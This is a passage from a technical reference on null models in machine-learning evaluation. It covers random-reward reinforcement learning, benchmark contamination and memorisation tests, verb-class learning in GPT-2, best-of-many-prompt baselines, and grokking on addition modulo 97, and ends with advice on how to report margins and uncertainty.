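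Random errors alone can produce a gap between the two scores. A system that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The selection of questions matters too, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, so many failures probably came from misreading the picture.

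Inconsistency alone shows only that a model is unreliable, whatever method it uses. Better evidence of memorisation would be a model that reliably solved the published version of a problem but reliably failed new versions of equal difficulty.

### A model that improved on random rewards

Null models also matter for claims that training has improved a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common version, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

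advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way but replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

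| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are correct, so they serve the same purpose as shuffled labels. The run with random rewards is therefore a null model for the claim that correct rewards taught the model to reason. Training with correct rewards beats it by only 7.7 points. Without this comparison, the full 29.1-point gain would have looked like the result of learning from correct answers.

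Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did not help most other models, and that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly helped more.

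Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The researchers produced much of the improvement without any training by making each answer begin with a sentence saying that the model would use Python, which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. A change of prompt is therefore a strong null model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

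### Had the model stored the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination, so in *Reasoning or Memorization?* they gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
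| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen by prediction alone, and the new benchmarks control for that. Qwen completed none of their problems but 54.6% of those in MATH-500, which is strong evidence that it had seen MATH-500 before.

Given the same truncated problems, Qwen produced the correct final answer for 53.6% of MATH-500. This result is more extreme than a choices-only baseline because the question often could not be inferred from the truncated text. The score is also higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with complete questions, though they used a different prompt format.

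Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format considerably lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model learning to handle that format, which returned its score to roughly what it had been without the format. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the method a program uses to extract the final answer can by itself shift scores on such problems by up to 10 points. To support a claim about training, researchers should therefore compare the trained model with the untrained model given its best prompt.

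Wu and colleagues then needed problems that Qwen could not have stored. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would hardly ever be positive. They gave partial credit for close answers:

reward = 1 − ½ × min(error, 1) − ½ × min(relative error, 1)

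Wu and colleagues trained on 700 problems and held out 300, using expressions of 5 steps in one experiment and 10 in another. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. They concluded that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination. They argued that if the model's mathematical strength explained the gain, random rewards should have helped on the new problems too.

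That argument is weaker than the completion test because the two sets of problems differ in more than contamination. One has long calculations with decimals and the other has competition problems stated in words, and a model can be good at one kind and poor at the other.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for stored answers inside the network. As they trained Qwen with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one and found that answers were retrieved mainly in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered scores on the affected benchmarks. The model may therefore have stored the answers before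 this training but not yet been retrieving them, which would explain why it scored only 49.4%.

Yan and colleagues' analysis partly assumes its conclusion, because it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. Contamination also poorly explains the results on Minerva Math, one of their two main examples. Minerva Math showed one of the largest shifts under useless rewards, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only one of its 272 problems (0.4%). The model might remember these problems in other wordings, which a word-for-word test would miss, or the gain might have another cause. Yan and colleagues themselves suggest that Qwen's slight improvement on LiveMathBench came from better formatting, since the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

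### Clipping and the strength of the model

Contamination doesn't explain how random rewards could bring out stored answers, since on average these rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. The usual limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% reaches the upper limit at 60%, but a token at 85% can never reach it, because a 20% increase would take it to 102%. The limit therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do.

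This is compatible with contamination, and Wu and colleagues use both explanations together. Clipping could strengthen a stored answer or a habit of writing Python. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the characteristic rise in accuracy and use of code disappeared, although results varied widely between runs without it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with it declined. They also found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. But the larger part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small, consistent bias could accumulate, so the improvements without clipping are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation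 is.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already correct. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, ideal rewards would give the correct answers a total push, before the division by the standard deviation, of

n × (G − n) ÷ G

When n of G sampled answers are correct, accurate rewards give the correct ones a total push of n × (G − n) ÷ G, which is 3 for 12 correct answers out of 16. Random rewards provably lose the same amount on average, so the average push is zero however strong the model is. The variance around that average falls from 1 with 8 correct answers to 0.75 with 12. The theory therefore explains why training is smoother for a strong model, but not why its score should go up.

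Chen and colleagues' experiments give the idea some support. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, even though ordinary Llama models had not, so the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. Contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce it, since the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains despite possible contamination. But the Llama result doesn't rule out contamination as a factor, because they acknowledge that both DeepSeek-R1 and the model the Llama version was built from show contamination on MATH-500.

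### Random rewards on problems that nobody had stored

Mao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that random rewards can work without stored answers. They used synthetic word problems and copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of its training. At the end of general pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards then added an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. A copy saved soon afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more carefully selected, task-focused text, solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

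The eight runs behind this average varied widely, and the four that reached 59.0% to 77.5% produced most of the gain. Across the 12 copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three. Wu and colleagues also found random rewards unstable, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

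Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the answers was responsible by training the earlier and later copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. When both trained on the later copy's answers, the earlier copy gained an average of 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models, because everything else was identical. Chen and colleagues' theory can't explain it, because it considers only the number of correct answers in a group.

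In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned solutions from the training questions, because they contained no problems. It may have learned only to respond to the instruction more usefully. Mao and colleagues describe the gains as "dormant capability", but accept that the model may only have found a better way of producing answers.

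Contamination remains the best explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, given the completed problems and the weak results on newer tests. It can't explain random-reward training in general, and Gupta and Joshi leave open which of the rival accounts is right. Whatever the mechanism, a gain in score after training doesn't show that the rewards taught the model anything unless it exceeds the gain under random rewards.

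### Problems that nobody had solved

Generated problems usually belong to a familiar type, so a model can solve them with a method it has learned. An open conjecture is a harder test. No training text contains a proof of it, so an exact-match table and a nearest-neighbour table would both fail. Lucky guesses are also much less of a concern, because a program that checks proofs would reject a faulty step. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that Llama got the right number for one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning.

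Models passed this kind of test repeatedly in 2026. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Stored answers can't explain such results if the problem really was open.

An episode in October 2025 shows why that condition matters. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it was a literature search, so the right null model would have been a search engine.

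The Navier–Stokes case raises the narrower question of whether the method was already available. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found with AI, that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

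Neither side's account involves a finished proof that the model could have copied. If Buckmaster is right, the model carried out a difficult plan whose central idea came from people, whereas if OpenAI is right, it may also have found the plan. Either would be far beyond a lookup table, but only finding the plan would be evidence that the system can choose a method for a problem this difficult. To tell which account is right, one would need the training data and a record of everything else that reached the model, including its instructions, its prompts and any material it searched.

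Solving a problem with a published method still requires recognising that the method applies, adapting it and completing the details, and much human mathematics consists of this work. Researchers could test how much a model's solution depends on a known method by removing the papers that introduced the method from the training data and giving the model the same problem, as Marosi and Antal did on a small scale when they removed every game with a check from their chess data.

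## How strong should a null model be, and how is the comparison reported?

A network's advantage over a null model shows little if the same null model with a different setting would have matched the network. This problem arose in a dispute about whether GPT-2 learns classes of verbs before it learns individual verbs.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, compared two accounts of how children learn verbs. On the abstraction-first account, a child learns early that "give" and "sell" belong to one class and fills in the details of each verb later. On the exemplar-first account, the child stores the sentences it hears, and classes emerge gradually from these examples. To find out which account better fits a language model, Jian and Manning examined 450 snapshots of GPT-2 small taken during its training. The main comparison used 35 verbs like "give" and 36 verbs of motion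 like "go". The researchers gave GPT-2 sentences that broke off after one of these verbs and "to the", and recorded its probabilities for the next word. A verb like "give" makes a recipient such as "public" likely, and a verb like "go" makes a place such as "airport" likely.

They measured the difference between GPT-2's predictions for two verbs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with nothing in common. GPT-2 began to separate the two classes about 50 training steps before it began to separate verbs within a class. For another two classes, with verbs like "meet" and "spray", it began to do both at the same time.

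Their null model counted which words occurred with each verb and applied add-k smoothing with k = 0.5. As it was given more text, verbs of the same class moved apart first and the classes became distinct only later, which is the reverse of what happened in GPT-2. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that an example-based learner lacks.

### Two learners that only memorise

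Houghton and Kapatsinski tested whether other memorising learners would also show the exemplar-first order. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Verbs in the same class share many likely next words. But both of the learners they tested estimate each verb's next-word probabilities only from observations of that verb, and neither has any representation of a class.

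The Zero-Sensitivity Learner moves smoothly from complete ignorance to the right answer:

estimate = (1 − α) × (equal probability for every word) + α × (the verb's true probabilities)

Here α stands for the stage of learning and rises from nearly 0 to 1.

The Variable-Sensitivity Learner counts words as they arrive and applies add-k smoothing, as Jian and Manning's null model did. The constant k determines how strongly the learner reacts to a single observation. Before any observations, each word has a probability of 0.1%. The first observation raises the observed word's probability to 9.2% with k = 0.01, but only to 0.2% with k = 1. As k grows, the second learner behaves more like the first.

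The result also depends on the criteria used to date the two events. Houghton and Kapatsinski said that a learner had separated the classes once at least 10% of the verbs passed a rank test, which checks whether a verb is further from the other class than from its own, regardless of how much further. They said that verbs within a class had separated once their average divergence stayed above 0.01 for three checks in a row. Suppose that early in learning, verbs of the same class are 0.001 apart and verbs of different classes are 0.002 apart. The rank test can already detect the classes, but the distance within a class has to grow tenfold to reach the 0.01 threshold.

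A learner that improves smoothly will therefore usually seem to learn the classes first. The Zero-Sensitivity Learner did so in 85% of 5,400 runs. The order was reversed in 12%, mostly when the classes were hard to tell apart in the data, and 3% of runs met neither criterion or only one of them. The Variable-Sensitivity Learner could produce either order:

| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Same time | No order detected |
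|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

A single observation of each verb is enough to explain the top row. Suppose two verbs of the same class have each occurred once, followed by different words. Their divergence is about 0.06 with k = 0.01, which is six times the threshold, but about 0.0002 with k = 1. The sensitive learner separates individual verbs because of chance differences in the first few examples, before it has enough data to show what the class has in common.

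Jian and Manning used k = 0.5, the value at which the simulated learner switches from one order to the other. That is probably a coincidence, because the effect of k also depends on vocabulary size and each verb's frequency. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more frequent than others, as they are in real text, the switch came at a k of about 3 to 5. They used simulated verbs throughout, so they haven't shown that Jian and Manning's own count model would change its order. Running that model on the same text with several values of k would show whether it does.

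The simulations do show that the order of the two events is poor evidence of abstraction. Jian and Manning had other evidence. For example, they found that the probability of a typical noun like "airport" changed in step across verbs of the same class early in training. But the Zero-Sensitivity Learner would show this too, since it steadily raises the probability of "airport" for every verb that "airport" often follows.

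Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that the distinction between memorisation and abstraction may not even make sense for a network, because learning which words follow "give" includes learning what "give" has in common with "sell", and they don't claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. They also cite evidence that transformers combine observations of a particular item with averages over its class, which would make GPT-2 less sensitive to single observations. That evidence partly undermines the comparison, because their own learners never combine information across verbs. An invented verb could be a better test. If a network has seen the verb in only one construction and correctly predicts what follows it in another, it must be using something it learned from other verbs, which neither of these learners can do.

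### Searching as widely as the researcher

A null model can also be too weak because it had fewer attempts. A language model's accuracy often depends on the exact prompt, so researchers try many prompts and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If q is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than x answers right, then

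chance that the best of t guessers gets at least x right = 1 − qᵗ

If only one prompt was tried on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 right answers would be good evidence against guessing, because a single guesser does at least that well 2.8% of the time. If 60 is the best score from many prompts, the evidence is weaker. The best of 10 guessers does at least that well 25% of the time, and the best of 200 almost always does. The best of 10 guessers scores 57.5% on average. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average that high, so a larger test greatly reduces the inflation from picking the best prompt.

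Yauney and Mimno tried 200 prompts, each with its own choice of worked examples, for every combination of six small language models, 16 tasks and three prompt lengths. The best prompt beat chance in 255 of the 288 combinations, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did no better than the expected best score of 200 random guessers. When they reanalysed published results from stronger models, between 3% and 10% of the above-chance scores did not beat this stricter baseline.

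Their formula assumes the guessers are independent. Different prompts to one model tend to produce similar answers, so 200 prompts give fewer than 200 independent chances to be lucky, and the baseline may be too strict. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The right baseline is then a single guesser.

The same mistake is easy to make inside a network, where there are many more places to look. A 2026 pilot searched the parameters of a small language model for neurons that each wrote a particular programming idiom. All 13 idioms passed because the null model, a set of 500 random directions, produced no matches. But the search had covered about 396,000 directions. The apparent discovery disappeared when the pilot searched random directions equally widely, because the neurons' match rates were then only 0.7 to 1.8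 times those of the random directions.

Fitting an alignment is also a kind of search, because it selects the best of many possible alignments. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on two versions of Othello that had the same rules but used different tokens for the squares. Linear probes gave them 192 directions for each version, one for each of the three possible states of each square. The two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after they rotated one set to best fit the other. But the same procedure raised the similarity of randomly shuffled probes from 0.03 to 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even unrelated sets fairly close together. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore the difference between 0.98 and 0.68, which is still large.

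### Null models for claims of memorisation

Researchers who claim that a network memorised something also need a null model, because a passage that the network completes word for word may simply be predictable. The null model must predict text well without having been trained on the passage. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use the same language model as the null, testing it on similar passages that were not in its training data.

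Researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of passages from Wikipedia and checked whether it continued them exactly. They took 5,000 passages from entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the continuation had to match for 10 tokens, the model succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When it had to match for 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so exact matches were rarer but each was much better evidence of memorisation.

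Cooper and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the passages. They calculated a p-value for each training passage from the number of unseen passages that scored at least as high, using the permutation-test formula. Researchers choose an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, which determines how high a passage's probability must be to pass. At a rate of about 0.1%, the share of training passages that passed exceeded the false-positive rate by 1.06 percentage points for 10 tokens and 2.64 for 50. A passage that doesn't pass may still be memorised, since another prompt might bring it out.

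The comparison depends on how well the unseen text matches the training text. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *The Hunger Games*, the researchers compared it with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a book by the same author that appeared after the training data ended. The newer book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had probably seen many times. The researchers removed these quotations because they would have put memorised text in the null model and set the threshold too high. They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. Passages above it covered 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. In the same test, they found almost no memorisation of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

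A powerful search can create a false impression of memory too. One earlier method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a quotation, and counts the quotation as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B. They then used it to get a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after that model's training. The method can succeed without any memory of the text, so its success with the Gretzky quotation doesn't show that the model had memorised the line.

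Morris and colleagues found almost equal completion rates for training and unseen passages, and treated exact completion as weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data may have contained near-copies of the "unseen" passages, and that finding no difference with one kind of prompt doesn't show that other prompts would find none. They argue that exact completion can be very strong evidence when it is compared with a matched null model.

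### A worked design: addition modulo 97

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a network has learned addition modulo 97 rather than just stored the sums in its training data. Modulo 97 means you divide the ordinary sum by 97 and keep the remainder, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The numbers 0 to 96 form 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, with 97 possible answers. The researcher trains the network on a random half of the pairs and tests it on the other half.

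Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this design in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division, then tested them on the rest. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. Within a range of training set sizes, the networks eventually reached 100% accuracy on the test examples, sometimes long after they had fitted the training examples perfectly. They called this delayed improvement grokking. On division, one network learned the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to reach similar accuracy on the test examples.

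An exact-match table stores the training half and guesses on everything else. The table contains no test pairs, so it scores 1 ÷ 97, or 1.0%. A network that scores 100% seems to be 99 points better than the strongest null model.

But addition gives the same answer in either order, and a table that can swap the two numbers does much better. If 12 + 30 is in the test half, there is a 50% chance that 30 + 12 is in the training half. The 97 pairs that add a number to itself have no separate mirror image. The table's expected score is therefore

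(share of test pairs with a known mirror) + (share without) ÷ 97 = 49.5% + 50.5% ÷ 97 = 50.0%

This table is still a null model for addition. Swapping also works for multiplication, so it doesn't require any knowledge of sums. A network can easily learn the same shortcut. Power and colleagues point out that a transformer only has to ignore the positions of the two numbers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the simpler networks have the shortcut built in. They add the vectors for the two numbers before processing them, so 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 are the same input. That study trains on 20% of the pairs, so about a fifth of the test inputs for these networks are identical to training inputs. The swapping table would score 20.6% on that test set.

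Researchers have also looked for signs that trained networks use the shortcut. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that test pairs whose mirror image is in the training set "behave almost like training pairs". *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), however, found that a network trained in the standard way didn't reliably give the same answer to a + b and b + a, even for training pairs, until it generalised. Networks therefore differ in when they learn to swap, so the safest test is one in which swapping doesn't help.

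To do this, the researcher keeps each pair and its mirror image in the same half. There are 4,656 groups of two mirror-image pairs and 97 pairs that add a number to itself, which makes 4,753 groups to divide at random. The swapping table's store then contains no test pair's mirror image, so its score returns to 1.0%.

Keeping mirrors together also makes the task harder, because the network sees fewer different sums. If a + b and b + a count as one sum, a random half of the 9,409 pairs contains about 3,540 different sums, while half of the groups contain about 2,376. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* suggests that this number determines when a network begins to generalise. In a single run with a modulus of 61, a network trained on 33% of the pairs with mirrors kept together did not generalise within 15,000 updates. Raising the share to 55% gave the network as many different sums as a random 33%,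 and 9 of 10 runs then met the study's criterion. For a modulus of 97, the researcher would have to train on about 75% of the groups to match the number of different sums in a random half of the pairs.

A lower score on the stricter test can be better evidence than a higher score on the easier one. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), removing one of each pair of mirror images with a modulus of 53 limited test accuracy to 85%. The swapping table would score about 2% on that test, so the network's margin would be about 83 points. On an ordinary random split, the table scores about 50%, so even a perfect network could beat it by only about 50 points.

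Mirror images can leak between halves in other kinds of data too. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that learned which of two replies people preferred. Each comparison appeared in the data twice, once with the signs of all its numbers reversed, and a random split often put one version in each half. The probe's design guaranteed that if it got one version right, it also got the other right, so it got credit on the test for examples it had already learned. The paper recommends splitting the data by comparison and checking that no comparison appears in both halves.

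### When a null model contains the rule

The researcher could keep strengthening the table. For example, it could also regroup sums, using the fact that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). If 4 + 5 = 9, 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 + 5 = 12 are stored, the table can derive 3 + 9 = 12 even if that sum is not stored. Each test pair can be derived in about 95 ways, and each way requires three stored sums. With half of the pairs in the table, the chance that all 95 fail is about (7/8)⁹⁵, or three in a million. The regrouping table would therefore score almost 100% on either split.

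Regrouping is a general rule that applies to new cases, so this table now has abstract structure. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that networks generalise because they learn symmetries such as swapping and regrouping. The table could still serve as a null model for a narrower claim, for example that the network represents the numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation. But because the table scores 100%, accuracy on this test can't support that claim, and the researcher would have to look inside the network.

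A table that copies the answer from any stored pair with the same sum also scores 100%, but it isn't a null model for any claim about addition, because it has to add 60 and 50 to find a stored pair with the same sum.

| System | Random half | Mirrors kept together | Null model for addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match table | 1.0% | 1.0% | Yes |
| Table that swaps | 50.0% | 1.0% | Yes |
| Table that swaps and regroups | about 100% | about 100% | Only for narrower claims |
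| Table that copies from the same sum | 100% | 100% | No |

An analysis can easily, and accidentally, supply the rule it is meant to detect. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) examines a filter that averages a network's outputs over all pairs with the same sum. When the experimenters applied the filter to a lookup table for addition modulo 113, the table's accuracy on new pairs rose from about chance to 100%. Applying the filter requires knowing which pairs have the same sum, so the filter can produce correct answers for new pairs from stored ones. The filtered outputs of one network were 95.14% accurate early in training, but this accuracy alone does not show that the network already contained a method for adding.

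In multi-digit addition, a null model can combine pieces of different examples. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests one that builds answers from the single-digit steps it has seen. It gets every answer right on a random split with 80% of the data for training. On a split that tests whether a system can swap the numbers being added, it scores 9.1%, or 100% if it is allowed to swap them. This null model already contains much of the column addition method that children learn, so it is a good comparison for a claim that a network has gone beyond single-digit steps, but not for a claim that the network can add.

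### What to report

A report should give the score of the strongest null model that still lacks the structure in question, and the network's margin over it. If the null model has settings, such as k in the verb simulations, the researcher should try a range of them. It is fairer to choose the best setting on separate data, because choosing it on the test items would inflate the null model's score by luck, just as choosing the best of many prompts does.

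The margin depends on how many items the null model already gets right, so it also helps to report the margin as a share of the room above the null model:

share of the room = (network's score − null model's score) ÷ (100% − null model's score)

Imagine a network that has stored its training pairs, can swap the numbers, and correctly answers a fifth of the test pairs that the swapping table gets wrong. Its results on the two splits would be:

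| | Random half | Mirrors kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 60% | 20.8% |
| Swapping table | 50% | 1.0% |
| Margin (points) | 10 | 19.8 |
| Share of the room | 20% | 20% |

The scores and margins differ, but the share is the same because the network has the same ability in both cases. Similarly, when hard items rose from 5% to 50% of the invented grammar test at the start of this reference, the margin over the nearest-noun rule grew from 2.6 to 30.8 points, while the share of the room rose only from 52% to 62%. The share was lower on the easiest test because the network also made a few mistakes on items that the rule got right.

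The share becomes unreliable when the null model is nearly perfect, because a few errors can then change it greatly. A weak null model also inflates the share. Chawla and colleagues use a similar scale for predicting Othello moves, on which 0 is the performance of choosing at random among all possible moves and 1 is perfect. Their networks all score above 0.98, but a stronger null model would lower the scores.

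The uncertainty in the margin should come from a comparison on the same items. Let b be the number of items that only the network gets right, c the number that only the null model gets right, and n the total. The margin is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

In the grammar example, only the network was right on 124 of the 1,000 items, and only the nearest-noun rule was right on 4. The network's margin is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 1.07, so a 95% interval runs from about 9.9 to 14.1. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items would give a wider interval than necessary, about 9.0 to 15.0.

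The formula assumes that the items are independent, but mirror images such as 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 are not. A network that gets one right will probably get the other right too. In the modular addition test, the researcher should therefore count each mirror-image pair as one case, which could make the interval up to about 40% wider. The interval still doesn't cover differences between training runs. A network trained again with another random split and other starting parameters may generalise much later or not at all, so the report should include the results of several runs.

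The researcher should choose the null models, the split and the measure of success before seeing the network's results. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep the null model that gives the largest margin. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state exactly what they are testing and against which alternatives. The researcher should also report the number of attempts, because without it nobody can construct a null model that gets as many attempts. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on learning from examples in a prompt, Yauney and Mimno found three that said they reported the best score from several prompts. Only one of those three gave the number of times it had used the test questions.

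Researchers who fix their null models in advance can still add a stronger one later. If they had planned to use only the exact-match table for addition and then thought of a table that also allows the two numbers to be swapped, they should report both tables and state which one they added later.
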